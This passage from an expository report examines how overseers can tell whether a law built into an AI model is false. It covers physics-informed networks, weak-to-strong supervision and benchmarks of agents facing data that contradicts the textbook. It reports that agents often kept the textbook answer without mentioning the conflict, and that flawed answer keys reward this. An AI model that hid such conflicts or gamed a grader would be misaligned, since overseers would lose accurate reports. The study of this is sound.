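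In general, an audit recovers the law that a network obeys, and comparing that law with the documentation shows only whether the two agree. A network trained on Newton's law would pass an audit for Newton's law even if its task was to predict Mercury's orbit, which that law gets slightly wrong. A network that learned from measurements as well as the equation might fail an audit without being in error, because it had moved towards a better value than the documented one. An overseer needs measurements to find out whether the law is true.

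### When a wrong equation competes with measurements

If the loss includes measurements, a wrong equation pulls the network's answer away from them, as in the earlier example where the data gave 10 and the law gave 8. Otchere and Shields (2026), in *Effective Dimensionality as an Operator Invariant for Physics-Preserving Constraint Adaptation*, treat this as a trade-off because an equation also makes the answer less sensitive to noise. Other researchers have measured how large this bias is and where it appears.

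In *Wrong Operator or Blind Design?*, Fock (2026) simulated heat spreading along a rod in three overlapping patterns, each with its own diffusion rate. The rates were 0.010 for the strongest pattern and 0.005 and 0.020 for the others, but the fitted equation allowed only one rate for all three. The fit settled on about 0.0070, 30% below the strongest pattern's rate. A physics-informed network and an ordinary curve fit gave almost the same value, so the equation caused the bias, not the neural network. Removing the noise from the data didn't help.

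The error in the predicted temperatures gave little sign that the model's diffusion rate was wrong. At about 3% noise, the error was 1.36 times the noise, and at 7% it was only about half the noise. A scientist who judged the model by its predictions could have published a diffusion rate that was wrong by almost a third.

Fock found a better warning by fitting the rate separately to each quarter of the time period. If the equation is correct, the fitted rate is the same in every quarter, apart from noise. With the wrong equation, it fell from 0.0093 in the first quarter to 0.0066 in the last, because the patterns fade at different speeds and so their mixture changes. A statistical test for this drift flagged all 30 data sets from the three-rate rod. It also wrongly flagged 11 of 200 data sets for which the equation was correct.

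Another of Fock's tests checks whether the errors left after fitting behave as they should under a correct equation. It also detected the wrong equation in all 30 data sets. But when the equation lacked a reaction term of one particular strength, this test detected the error in only 2 of 30 cases, while the drift test detected it in all 30. This test also flagged 30 of 200 networks whose equation was correct but whose training had stopped too early. Unlike the audit, these tests use measurements, so they can show that a law does not fit the system, though a flag may have another cause.

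The bias can be largest in a part of the model that nobody measures directly. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Latent representation learning based model correction and uncertainty quantification for PDEs*, simulated a quantity u that grows through a reaction proportional to u(1 − u). They fitted an equation in which the reaction was instead an adjustable multiple of cos(u). The error rose from 0.2% to 3% in u and from 0.2% to 42% in the reaction. With sparse, noisy data, the model's uncertainty estimates also became unreliable. In a cavity flow, treating the fluid's varying viscosity as constant left errors of 10% and 16% in the two components of velocity.

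The measurements above came from simulations, but Lei, Gong and colleagues (2025) used records from road detectors in Utah for *Potential failures of physics-informed machine learning in traffic flow modeling*. During training, they penalized a network for departing from one of two traffic models. The simpler model, LWR, treats traffic as a fluid in which cars are neither created nor destroyed. ARZ adds a rule for how drivers adjust their speed. Even with the best of 15 penalty weights, the equations improved the predictions by at most 1.2%, and in one case made them slightly worse.

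Lei and colleagues looked for a conflict during training by comparing three possible updates at each step, based on the data, the equation or both. The combined update improved accuracy more than either of the others in only 8% of steps with ARZ and 4% with LWR. Training on the ARZ equations alone gave errors about as large as those from predicting zero everywhere.

This doesn't prove that the traffic equations are false. Lei and colleagues put much of the blame on the data, which were five-minute averages from detectors about 110 to 1,200 metres apart. At those distances, a standard rule for solving such equations numerically would call for readings every 4 to 40 seconds. The same kinds of network had worked well in an earlier study with readings every 1.5 seconds.

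Becerra-Zuniga, Lacasa and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Consistency Between Physics and Data*, deliberately produced the opposite conflict by training networks on a correct equation and data from simulations of varying accuracy. With coarse data, the networks' error stopped falling at a level set by the data's inaccuracy, but this limit effectively vanished with very fine data. If a network cannot satisfy both the equation and the data, either one may be wrong, as one would expect from Duhem's argument.

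### Large models trained on many laws

The loss cannot show that a law is false, whatever the network's size. A language model trained on a thousand constraints would also score well on a false one by obeying it.

The audit is harder to apply to a language model, because its text has no rates of change to insert into an equation. An overseer could instead ask the model for the heights of a falling object at several times and calculate which acceleration fits them. Repeating this for different objects and settings would resemble Fock's drift test, since a single constant should fit all the answers if the law holds throughout. None of these researchers tried this on a language model, and their false-alarm rates would not apply to one. A language model may also follow different laws in different contexts, just as the late version of o3 did not keep its promise of honesty in every context.

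Training a model on many laws could help expose a false one if the false law conflicts with true laws about the same quantities. Such a conflict raised ρ when the equation and the architecture contained different rates. But a large model's training texts, its constraints and the program that grades it may all be based on the same textbooks. They could then all contain the same false law, just as the equation and the architecture both contained the wrong rate in one experiment.

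The most important difference between these networks and a large language model is what they have learned before being trained on a false law. The networks for Burgers' equation had about 900 adjustable numbers, which started at random values, so training on a wrong equation gave them a wrong answer without displacing a correct one. A large language model may already have learned from measurements that contradict a law before anyone penalises it for breaking that law. These experiments therefore measure the bias that a false law causes, but they can't measure how far training suppresses what a model has already learned.

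## Experiments with constraints that data can overrule

Engineers often know that an equation is incomplete, so they have looked for ways to use it without forcing every answer to obey it. A network can learn an addition to the stated law, obey only part of a symmetry, or give answers that differ from those of the model that supervises it.

### Adding a learned correction

Ma and colleagues train two networks together. The solution network takes a description of a problem, such as a fluid's starting speeds, and predicts what happens. Software then calculates the stated equation's residual for that prediction. The correction network takes the problem and the prediction, and outputs a number that the program adds to the residual at each point. If N₀(u) is the residual for a predicted solution u, c is the correction and w is the weight given to measurements, training minimises the average of

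(N₀(u) + c)² + w(u − measurement)².

If the equation leaves out an effect, c can supply it. The first term can then reach zero at the true solution, so the equation no longer pulls the prediction away from the measurements.

The correction also weakens the constraint. Setting c to −N₀(u) makes the first term zero for any prediction, so without measurements the equation would rule nothing out. The equation still helps when there are measurements, because one correction network has to work for all the training problems, which numbered between 200 and 2,000.

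Ma and colleagues simulated several systems and gave the networks false versions of the equations. The table shows the error in the solution as a fraction of the solution's size.

| Problem | Fault in the equation | Wrong equation and data | Data alone | Wrong equation, data and correction | True equation and data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substance that spreads and reacts | Reaction ignores the amount present | 161% | 0.36% | 0.19% | 0.09% |
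| Burgers' equation | False extra term | 14.2% | 2.1% | 0.99% | 0.79% |
| Burgers' equation | No viscosity | 6.6% | 2.1% | 0.95% | 0.79% |
| Cavity flow (horizontal speed) | Varying viscosity treated as constant | 22.1% | 1.8% | 0.82% | 0.66% |
| Compressed elastic beam | Large deformations ignored | 1.2% | 0.42% | 0.21% | 0.05% |

In every row, the network did better with data alone than with data and an uncorrected wrong equation. With the correction added, its error was roughly half that of the data-only network. A false equation can therefore be worse than none and still contain information that a network can use once it is free to depart from the equation.

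The corrections were less accurate than the solutions. In the tests on Burgers' equation, the solution was about 1% off and the learned correction was 19% to 25% off, probably partly because the correction depends on slopes and curvatures, which magnify small errors. For example, a ripple only 0.001 high that repeats every 0.1 units has a curvature of up to about 4. An overseer who only wants predictions can mostly ignore the correction's error, but it matters a lot to one who wants to know what the law left out.

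Ma and colleagues also added random noise to some of the data, and the predictions stayed close to the truth. But the noise averaged zero, so the test does not cover a sensor that always reads too high.

### Letting a symmetry break

Many laws are claims that some change makes no difference. Parity conservation, for example, was the claim that physics works the same way in a mirror image. Engineers can build such a symmetry into a network by applying the same small filter in every orientation with equal weights. Under this hard constraint, turning the input by 90° always turns the output by 90°. A square looks the same after a quarter turn, so the network's output for a square must too. The network therefore can't learn to transform a square into a non-square rectangle, however many examples it trains on.

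Relaxed group convolution gives each orientation its own weight. (A group is a set of transformations, such as the four quarter turns, and a convolution slides a filter across the data.) The weights start equal, so the network initially obeys the symmetry. *Discovering Symmetry Breaking in Physical Systems with Relaxed Group Convolution* (Wang, Hofgard and colleagues, 2024) proves that training makes the weights differ only if the input or the target lacks the symmetry. If a turn leaves both unchanged, its weight affects the error in the same way as the weight for no turn, so training changes both weights by the same amount. When the network is trained to turn a square into a rectangle, the weights for 0° and 180° stay equal, as do those for 90° and 270°, but the two pairs become different. No penalty discourages this difference, so the symmetry need not bias the final answer as a positive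 λ does.

An overseer can also read from the weights which part of the symmetry failed. Wang and colleagues tried this on barium titanate, a crystal whose repeating block is a cube at high temperatures. Below about 120°C, the block's titanium atom moves off centre, and further cooling removes more of the symmetry. They trained networks to turn the cubic structure into each of two cooler ones. Of the cube's 48 symmetries, 8 kept equal weights for the warmer of these structures and 4 for the colder, matching the symmetries that crystallographers assign to them. However, the networks were given the correct structures as targets, so they did not predict the broken symmetry.

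In a simulated turbulent flow, the weights for different directions differed for large eddies but became nearly equal for the smallest. This agrees with Kolmogorov's hypothesis that small eddies have no preferred direction. For a swinging pendulum, the network had one weight for time running forwards and another for time running backwards. The two weights stayed equal when there was no friction and became different when there was.

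*Relaxed Equivariant Graph Neural Networks* (Hofgard, Wang and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to every rotation in three dimensions. The researchers simulated a charged particle moving through an electric and a magnetic field, and trained networks to predict the force on it without any information about the fields. A network with exact symmetry could not get its mean squared error below 0.07, while the relaxed network reached an error of one millionth. The relaxed network's extra weights formed two vectors that closely matched the directions and strengths of the fields. Both figures are training errors, and the experiment used only one path of the particle.

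The laws of electromagnetism have no preferred direction. The symmetry appeared to fail in this experiment because the network's input left out the fields, much as Newton's law appeared to fail for Uranus because astronomers had left out Neptune. Separated weights therefore show that something distinguishes one direction from another, but they don't show whether the law is false or the list of causes is incomplete. Hofgard and colleagues also found that either of two sets of weights could explain the stretching of a cube into a box.

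The method is also limited because someone has to choose in advance which symmetries to relax. Wang and colleagues add that it may fail when several outcomes are equally likely. For example, the titanium atom can move towards any of the cube's six faces, and the average of all six outcomes is symmetrical. Small samples can also produce different weights where the weights should be equal. In the simulated flow, the results near the top and bottom walls should have matched but did not, which the researchers attribute to the simulation being too short.

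### Overruling a weak supervisor

A language model's answers usually have no equation for data to correct. Researchers have instead studied what happens when a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels, as a stand-in for people supervising a superhuman model. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) began this work at OpenAI and measured how much of the performance gap between the two models the strong one recovers. If the weak model scores 60% and the strong model would score 80% after learning from correct labels, the gap is 20 points. A strong model that scores 75% after learning from the weak model's labels has recovered 15 of those points, or 75% of the gap.

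A student that copies its supervisor perfectly recovers nothing. Burns and colleagues therefore added a confidence term, which changes the target that the student learns from to

(1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's own answer,

with the student's answer rounded to 0 or 1. Suppose the supervisor gives a statement a 20% chance of being true and the student gives it 90%, which rounds to 1. With α = 0 the target is 20%. With α = 0.75, the value for the largest students, it is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75, or 80%. Even if the supervisor were certain that the statement was false, the target would be 75%. In training, α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of the run, so the student learns the task from the supervisor before it can disagree much.

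With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, the confidence term raised the median share of the performance gap recovered across 22 language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The student also copied fewer of its supervisor's mistakes. The term helped little, or did harm, when the two models were close in ability. It reinforces the student's confident answers whether they are right or wrong.

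Later tests gave mixed results. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025) used GPT-2 to supervise a model with 14 billion parameters. The confidence term raised the share of the gap recovered from 46% to 61% on science questions. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, it lowered the share from 4% to −11%, which means the student did worse than its supervisor. EleutherAI, a research group, tried several changes to the training on 21 sets of language tasks, and only one version of the confidence term showed possible signs of a consistent benefit.

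Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that a student can improve on its supervisor only by a limited amount, which shrinks as the two models agree more. Training on the supervisor's labels rewards this agreement. Burns and colleagues also found that students improve more on their supervisors when the supervisors' errors are hard to imitate. This is a problem for an overseer who supervises with a stated law, because a false law's errors are regular and a capable model could learn them easily.

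In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) select among the weak supervisor's labels before training the student. They first have the supervisor answer questions with known answers, and train a probe on its internal activity at the end of each answer to predict whether the answer is right. They then use this probe, the trust function, to score the supervisor's answers to new questions, and train the student only on the highest-scoring answers.

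The table shows accuracy in percent for some of their models. The random and trusted selections contained equal numbers of labels.

| Task and student | Weak supervisor | Student before training | Random weak labels | Trusted weak labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, Qwen3-14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| General knowledge, OLMo2-13B | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
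| Competition mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 4.3 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Chess puzzles, Qwen3-14B | 6.9 | 0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |
| Chess puzzles, OLMo2-13B | 28.5 | 0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |

Trusted labels did better than random ones in every row and sometimes matched or beat correct labels. But random weak labels gave most of the improvement in mathematics, and one chess student still scored 13 points below its counterpart trained on correct labels.

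About 5% of the chess moves that the trust function kept for the Qwen students disagreed with the official solutions. Stockfish, a very strong chess program, often rated these moves above the official ones. When the researchers replaced them with the official moves, Qwen3-14B's score fell from 44.1% to 43.6%. The method had kept some good moves that were wrong according to the official solutions. The researchers could recognise these moves as good only because they had Stockfish as a more reliable check, and an overseer who suspects that a scientific law is false usually has no such check.

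The trust function needs questions with known answers, and it works less well when the format of the task changes. It also favoured easier chess puzzles, which suggests it might discard the unusual cases where a discovery is most likely.

An overseer could train a similar function to predict where a law holds. An equation has no internal activity to read, so the function would use features of each case, such as speed or the strength of gravity. The training data would have to include known failures of the law, because a function trained only on cases where Newton's law worked would have predicted that it held for Mercury too.

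### New physics or a faulty sensor

A network that lets data overrule a law will also let bad data overrule it. For example, a correction fitted to OPERA's first timings would have led the network to predict that neutrinos travel faster than light, and the repeat measurement would have supported that prediction because it used the same faulty cable.

The spreading substance in Ma and colleagues' first problem shows how a correction absorbs such a fault. Suppose the stated equation is true, and that it is

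D·u″ − k·u = v,

where u is the amount of the substance, u″ its curvature in space, v a known input, and D and k are constants. If every sensor reads too high by b, the measured amount is m = u + b. Adding a constant doesn't change the curvature, so the measurements satisfy D·m″ − k·m = v − k·b. A constant correction of k·b then makes the equation fit perfectly. To the overseer, it would look as if an unknown source were adding the substance everywhere. Only independently known values, such as those at the edges of the region, might expose the fault.

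A correction is even harder to interpret if the law contains an unknown number. In 2001, Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan set out the standard statistical treatment, which describes each observation as the sum of a model's prediction, a discrepancy and random noise. The prediction depends on unknown parameters, and the discrepancy is what the model gets wrong even with the right parameters. *Process Optimization Under Uncertainty for Improving the Bond Quality of Polymer Filaments* (2026) explains that nobody can observe the discrepancy directly, because that would require knowing the parameters' true values.

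Suppose a probe drops an instrument on a newly discovered planet, where astronomers estimate that gravity accelerates falling objects by 9.8 metres per second squared. The instrument's speed gauge reads 9 metres per second after one second, 18 after two and 27 after three. Gravity's acceleration may be 9.0, or it may be 9.8 with a small rotor, which nobody told the overseer about, reducing it by 0.8. The gauge could also be reading 8% too low. If gravity's acceleration is g, and the rotor or gauge error changes the reading by d × t after t seconds, the data determine only that g + d = 9.0. Dropping the instrument a million times would measure this sum more precisely but would not separate g from d.

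A statistician can still calculate an answer, but the starting assumptions determine it. Suppose the statistician starts with 9.8 ± 0.1 for gravity and 0 ± 0.5 for the discrepancy. Bayes' rule divides the gap of 0.8 in proportion to the squares of these uncertainties, 0.01 and 0.25, so the estimate of gravity falls only to 9.77. A colleague who swaps the two uncertainties gets 9.03. Both report an uncertainty of about 0.1, and more drops would not reduce it or bring the two estimates closer. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) describes this as a general problem with Kennedy and O'Hagan's method, in which assumptions about the discrepancy can influence the estimate however much data researchers collect.

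Statisticians call this an identifiability problem, and it is a quantitative version of Duhem's argument. Zhou and colleagues warn that learned corrections to physical equations often have the same problem, because different corrected equations can fit sparse or noisy data about equally well.

Jenný Brynjarsdóttir and Anthony O'Hagan showed in 2014 that realistic information about the discrepancy can help. According to *Bayesian Projected Calibration of Computer Models* (2018), their example used information about the discrepancy's derivative, or rate of change. On the planet, an overseer might believe that air resistance is the only effect the law omits. Air resistance is negligible at low speed, so the discrepancy should hardly grow at first. The gauge shows an acceleration of 9.0 from the beginning, so the overseer would conclude that gravity is 9.0. But if the gauge reads 8% low, the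 extra assumption has only made the overseer more confident in a wrong value.

Good predictions do not resolve the ambiguity, because all three explanations predict that the same gauge will show 36 metres per second after four seconds. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) recommends adding a discrepancy when the remaining errors form a smooth pattern. In this example, setting gravity to 9.0 leaves no errors, so nothing would prompt the overseer to add one.

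*Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) distinguishes physical parameters, which have a true value in the world, from tuning parameters, which only help a model fit. The best-fitting value often differs from the true physical one. An engineer who only needs to predict the same instrument's next reading can use either, but an overseer who wants to revise a law needs the physical value, because only that will remain correct with a different instrument.

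### Turning a correction into a law that people can read

A correction network contains thousands of numbers, so an overseer cannot use it as a revised law until someone expresses it as a short equation. Ma and colleagues mention two methods, PDE-FIND and SINDy, that search data for equations with few terms. To apply this idea, a program would calculate the correction and candidate terms such as u, u³, u·uₓ and uₓₓ at many points. It would then look for the smallest set of terms that, multiplied by suitable constants, reproduces the correction.

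For Burgers' equation without viscosity, the right answer is a single term, uₓₓ, times a constant of size 0.01, which an engineer would recognise as the missing viscosity. Ma and colleagues did not take this step, and their learned correction was 19% off. If that error is unrelated to uₓₓ, the search could still find a constant close to 0.01. If it is proportional to uₓₓ, the constant could be anywhere from about 0.008 to 0.012. If it resembles another candidate term, the program might add a term for an effect that does not exist. The overseer should therefore keep every short equation that fits about equally well and look for an experiment on which they disagree.

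A short equation also makes it easier to plan tests that distinguish new physics from a faulty sensor. On the planet, the overseer could measure the instrument's fall with a second gauge that works on a different principle, and could use the original gauge to time a falling stone.

| Explanation | Instrument, second gauge | Stone, original gauge |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity is 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Gravity is 9.8 and a hidden rotor pushes upwards | 9.0 | 9.8 |
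| Gravity is 9.8 and the original gauge reads 8% low | 9.8 | 9.0 |

Each explanation predicts a different pair of results, so two measurements can distinguish between them even though a million repeats of the original drop could not. If the results match none of the predictions, the list is missing an explanation. Either way, the overseer should not change the stated law until the correction holds up with a different instrument.

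## Language models faced with evidence against the textbook

A large language model is trained on many texts that state a scientific law as fact, unlike a network that learns a correction to the law with no prior knowledge of it. Developers often train the language model further with rewards for giving accepted answers. This training could lead the model to explain away observations that reveal an exception to the law, so the overseer would have no violation to review.

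On the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson argues that people in societies with required beliefs stay sane by avoiding the topic or by thinking one thing and saying another. Language models can't easily do either, he says, because users expect detailed opinions from them on almost everything and their thoughts can't differ as easily from what they say. They have also learned many more facts that undermine the consensus than one person has. Hanson mainly worries that pressure to hold required beliefs could harm the models themselves, but his argument also implies that they will keep accepted beliefs despite strong evidence against them.

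Hanson supports this with an analogy to Winston, the broken hero of George Orwell's *1984*, rather than with measurements. One premise may be too strong, since the models that Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained to give wrong answers still favoured the true ones when offered a choice. A reader of the post replied that the pressure comes from companies protecting their brands and limiting their liability. If so, the pressure may be weak in most of science, because a company has less to fear from a surprising result in cell biology than from a political opinion. AI systems also produced proofs in 2026 that contradicted experts' expectations, so training on accepted knowledge doesn't always keep a model from departing from it.

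### Reversing the evidence in a data file

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested whether AI agents follow biological data that contradict the textbook. They chose 18 multiple-choice questions from BAISBench, which draws its questions from published studies of single cells. Each question came with a file listing how active each gene was in each cell, and a simple statistic calculated from the file gave the answer. Zhang and Li made versions of each file with the evidence intact, missing or reversed. They gave every version to the same agents, language models that write and run their own analysis programs, and the agents had no internet access.

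One question is which gene identified endothelial cells (the cells that line blood vessels) in the human hamstring tendon. The accepted answer is PECAM1, and the original file supports it. To withdraw the evidence, Zhang and Li deleted PECAM1 from the file. To reverse it, they swapped PECAM1's values in every cell with those of PAX7, a gene that marks muscle stem cells.

All 16 runs answered PECAM1 both with the file intact and after the deletion, although Claude Opus 5.5 had noticed that the gene was missing and called it "the only option left". After the swap, 11 runs still answered PECAM1 and five changed to PAX7.

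Across all 18 questions, the three Claude models answered 95% correctly with the data and 83% without it. Zhang and Li then applied a stricter standard. An agent got credit only if it answered correctly on the intact file, changed its answer or reported a problem when the evidence was missing, and gave the new answer when the evidence was reversed. The Claude models scored 41% by this standard.

| Model | Correct with data | Correct without data | Followed reversed evidence | Met the stricter standard |
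|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |

Haiku was the least accurate model when given the data, but it did best by the stricter standard. Part of its lead came from cases where it changed its answer when the evidence was missing but did not report that anything was wrong.

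The reversed files match a true exception more closely than files with evidence removed, because an agent that has lost the evidence for one option can still rule out the others. The Claude models followed the reversed evidence in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%.

Zhang and Li then replaced every gene name with a meaningless code in ten of the questions. Accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to guessing, but accuracy with data barely changed. The share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. So the agents could analyse the files all along, but their knowledge of the genes had probably been overriding the analysis.

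A rational scientist could show the same pattern. Suppose that, based on the textbooks, PECAM1 is 1,000 times as likely as PAX7 to be the right marker, and that one file in 100 has the two labels swapped by mistake. A file that favours PAX7 is 99 times as likely if PAX7 is the marker as if PECAM1 is, which still leaves odds of about 10 to 1 for PECAM1. If the names are hidden, the two genes start out equally likely, and the same file gives odds of 99 to 1 for the gene it favours. Keeping the accepted answer can therefore be correct, as it was for physicists who doubted OPERA's report of faster-than-light neutrinos.

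But a careful scientist would report the conflict, and in most runs where the agents kept the original answer, they never mentioned one. Distrust of strange data also explains only part of the result. Some reversals look biologically ordinary, such as a shift in the proportions of cell types, and the agents followed these only slightly more often, in 67% of runs. For an overseer, an unreported conflict is worse than a wrong answer because nobody knows to investigate it.

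Each agent also had to state how well the data supported its answer, and these statements were more useful than the answers. After a reversal, agents reported full support in only 13% of the runs where they kept the original answer, compared with 84% of the runs where they followed the data. An overseer who asks separately how well the data supports the answer would often get a warning even when the model repeats the textbook.

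### An answer key that rewards ignoring the data

Zhang and Li also scored these runs with the benchmark's original answer key, as would happen if nobody knew that the data were unusual. After the PECAM1 swap, the 11 runs that ignored the data got full marks and the 5 that followed the data got none. Across the questions, a run that followed reversed evidence had about an 11% chance of outscoring one that did not, counting a tie as half a win.

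Using a language model as the judge did not help. Two judges that saw the key and a shortened record of each analysis gave this chance as 12% and 10%. When Zhang and Li told the judges that matching the key was not enough, the chance rose to 83% and 73%. Adding an answer option for insufficient data more than halved the credit agents received when the evidence was missing. The option did not help with reversed files, where the data do support an answer.

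The same conflict can occur in files that nobody has edited. Zhang and Li first found 22 questions that a simple statistic could settle, but dropped four because the original data did not support the official answer. For two of the four, the data favoured a different gene. An agent that analysed those files correctly and trusted the result would lose marks in ordinary use.

Zhang and Li did not train any model on this key. If a developer did, analysis and recall would earn the same reward on most questions, because the data and the key usually agree. On the few questions where they disagree, recall would earn more. The earlier formula for reinforcement learning implies that a key with a few wrong entries could make a model much less likely to report the exceptions those entries miss.

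### Simulated worlds with different laws

An agent may be right to distrust an edited file, because the file contradicts real biology. In a simulated world, researchers can make the textbook law false.

*Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes LongChang, a system of 15 virtual rooms containing balls and boxes for a language model to explore. One room follows ordinary physics, and each of the others changes one law. In one of the altered rooms, two balls rise together when they are close. In another, a force drives a red ball north but stops for ten units of time whenever the model pushes or throws something. The model has up to 100 turns to move objects and build instruments, such as a pendulum. It gets no task and no hint that the physics has changed.

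At the end, the model writes a report, which another language model grades. The report counts as a discovery only if it correctly states the altered law and when it applies, and the recorded experiments support every claim.

Of 12 models, only OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra made any discoveries, in 16.7% of its runs. Its experiments supported 97.6% of its reports, but most of the reports were incomplete. For example, it established that two red balls attracted each other, but not how the attraction changed with distance. Claude Opus 5 also stated the right law in 16.7% of runs, but none of its reports passed the check on evidence.

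Some models continued with their planned experiments after observing an anomaly. When the red ball started moving by itself in the room with the northward force, GPT-6-Astra postponed its planned experiment and worked out the rule, but Gemini 3.7 Flash observed a similar movement and continued with its original plan. When the researchers asked GPT-6-Astra to find a law, warned it that the physics might be altered and gave it a clue about the room, its discovery rate rose to 28.6% and it needed fewer turns. Raising the limit to 500 turns did not help, because the model usually stopped after about 40.

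The ordinary room tested for the opposite mistake. The grader rejected 36% of the reports on this room, either because they claimed a new law that did not exist or because they explained normal behaviour without enough evidence. One DeepSeek model concluded that a grey tile had less friction because a ball rolled further on it, but the ball had been moving before each push. The grader rejected none of GPT-6-Astra's reports on this room. Most of the other models would have given an overseer some false reports and no complete discoveries.

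In *DiscoverPhysics*, Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) tell the model from the start that the laws may differ from real ones. Particles in their 22 worlds move under unusual forces, such as gravity that fades faster than normal with distance, or a force that periodically reverses. Some worlds also contain invisible particles. The model chooses the starting positions and speeds of test particles, then receives slightly noisy records of their paths. After several rounds, it submits an explanation in words and a program that predicts new paths. To pass, the model needs a program whose squared error is less than 10% of the variance in the paths and an explanation that scores at least 0.9 out of 1 on a rubric written by experts.

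Eleven models took the test. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26% of the worlds on a single attempt and half of them at least once in five attempts. GPT-5.5 passed 22% on a single attempt and 36% at least once in five. Newer models have since replaced both.

GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions, but its explanations stopped improving after about four rounds of experiments while its predictions kept getting better. Wiemann and colleagues interpret this as the model settling on a law early and then adjusting the law's numbers, much as Asaph Hall adjusted Newton's exponent. A model that works this way could tune the stated law to remove an anomaly that should have led to a new theory, and the overseer would see only a better fit.

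Most failures, however, occurred because the models ran too few informative experiments. For example, they measured at too few times to notice that a force was changing. An overseer could not attribute these failures to belief in the textbook, since a model with no beliefs about physics would also fail if it never collected the necessary data.

### Too little revision and too much

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) report on more than 25,000 runs by AI agents in eight fields, with tasks such as simulating molecules, identifying chemicals and working out hidden circuits. They used a language model to label each step in the agents' records with what the agent was doing, such as stating a hypothesis, gathering evidence or changing a belief. In 68% of the records, the agent obtained a result and went on without using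 it. In 71%, it never updated a belief, and only 26% contained a revision prompted by a refutation.

Agents ignored evidence in 82% of routine computing tasks, where many results call for no response, and in 60% of tasks that required testing hypotheses. The 60% figure is more relevant to discovery. The 26% is a share of all records, including any in which nothing refuted the agent's hypothesis, so it doesn't mean that agents ignored three refutations out of four. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, all of which are now old.

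Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite problem in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*. They had five models search for the best protein, catalyst or reaction conditions in seven sets of real measurements. In each round, a model saw all the results so far and chose the next batch of experiments. Another model read its written reasoning and estimated how strongly the first model believed that each ingredient belonged to the best combination.

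One way to detect overreaction is to compare how far a belief moves with how much its uncertainty falls. For a yes-or-no question, a belief with probability p has uncertainty p(1 − p), and its movement is the square of the change in p. If p goes from 0.5 to 0.8, the movement is 0.09, and uncertainty also falls by 0.09, from 0.25 to 0.16. If p then returns to 0.5, the total movement is 0.18, but uncertainty is back at 0.25. For someone who follows Bayes' rule, total movement equals the total fall in uncertainty on average, so extra movement means that beliefs swing too much.

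Akke and colleagues found extra movement in every model's beliefs, even after correcting for errors in measuring those beliefs, which can look like movement. Beliefs moved most in the first round, when the first data replaced most of what the model had believed. The models also chose new experiments close to those they had already been shown, although their reasoning mentioned exploration in 92% of cases. Hiding the earlier results restored exploration.

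Yet prior knowledge sometimes kept the models from choosing good options. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 consistently avoided the best ligand (a molecule that attaches to a metal catalyst) across 750 selections in total. Akke and colleagues list this among several biases specific to one data set. The effect resembles that of Bredt's rule, whatever the cause.

The studies conflict less than they seem to, partly because they measure different things. Ríos-García and colleagues checked whether agents used their results at all, while Akke and colleagues measured how far beliefs moved. An agent could ignore most of its results and still overreact to the few it uses.

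The strength of the starting belief probably matters too. Akke and colleagues note that earlier researchers saw models stick to their beliefs on familiar subjects when no new data arrived, and overreact to weak data on abstract problems. Their own tasks combined background knowledge with weak data, and the models overreacted. But general knowledge of chemistry seldom identifies the best of many combinations, so the models' starting beliefs were probably weakly held. The fact that PECAM1 marks endothelial cells may appear hundreds of times in a model's training data, and a stated scientific law is more like that fact than like a guess about a catalyst. An overseer should therefore expect models to revise too little when the evidence contradicts a famous law, and too much when it concerns a detail on which their starting beliefs are weak.

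Weak arithmetic is a less likely explanation for current models. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) invented classes of protein and gave models the starting probabilities and the results of experiments. The models generally broke Bayes' rule when they answered without step-by-step reasoning, but with it, modern models calculated the correct probabilities exactly in the simpler cases. With a tool for running programs, they also came close in cases where no exact formula exists. But the researchers supplied the starting probabilities, which an overseer usually can't do when an observation conflicts with a law.

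### Models that have read only old books

Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test of whether a model can go beyond everything in its training. In *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, Kanchwala (2026) reports a version called the "Einstein Test", in which developers would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity. In *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, 程 (2026) describes a version with a 1901 cutoff, in which the model has to reproduce Einstein's 1905 work, including special relativity.

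A model that passed the 1911 version would have correctly contradicted a law that nearly all its training texts supported. It could also have checked its answer against the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers already knew about. The overseers would know the right answer, so they could measure how often the model found it and how many false theories it produced.

To run the test, developers have to train a new model on old texts. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that instructions to a modern model, such as telling it to forget everything after 1911, do not reliably remove later knowledge. Several groups have trained models on old texts. Talkie, one of the largest, has 13 billion adjustable numbers and learned from 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) published before 1930.

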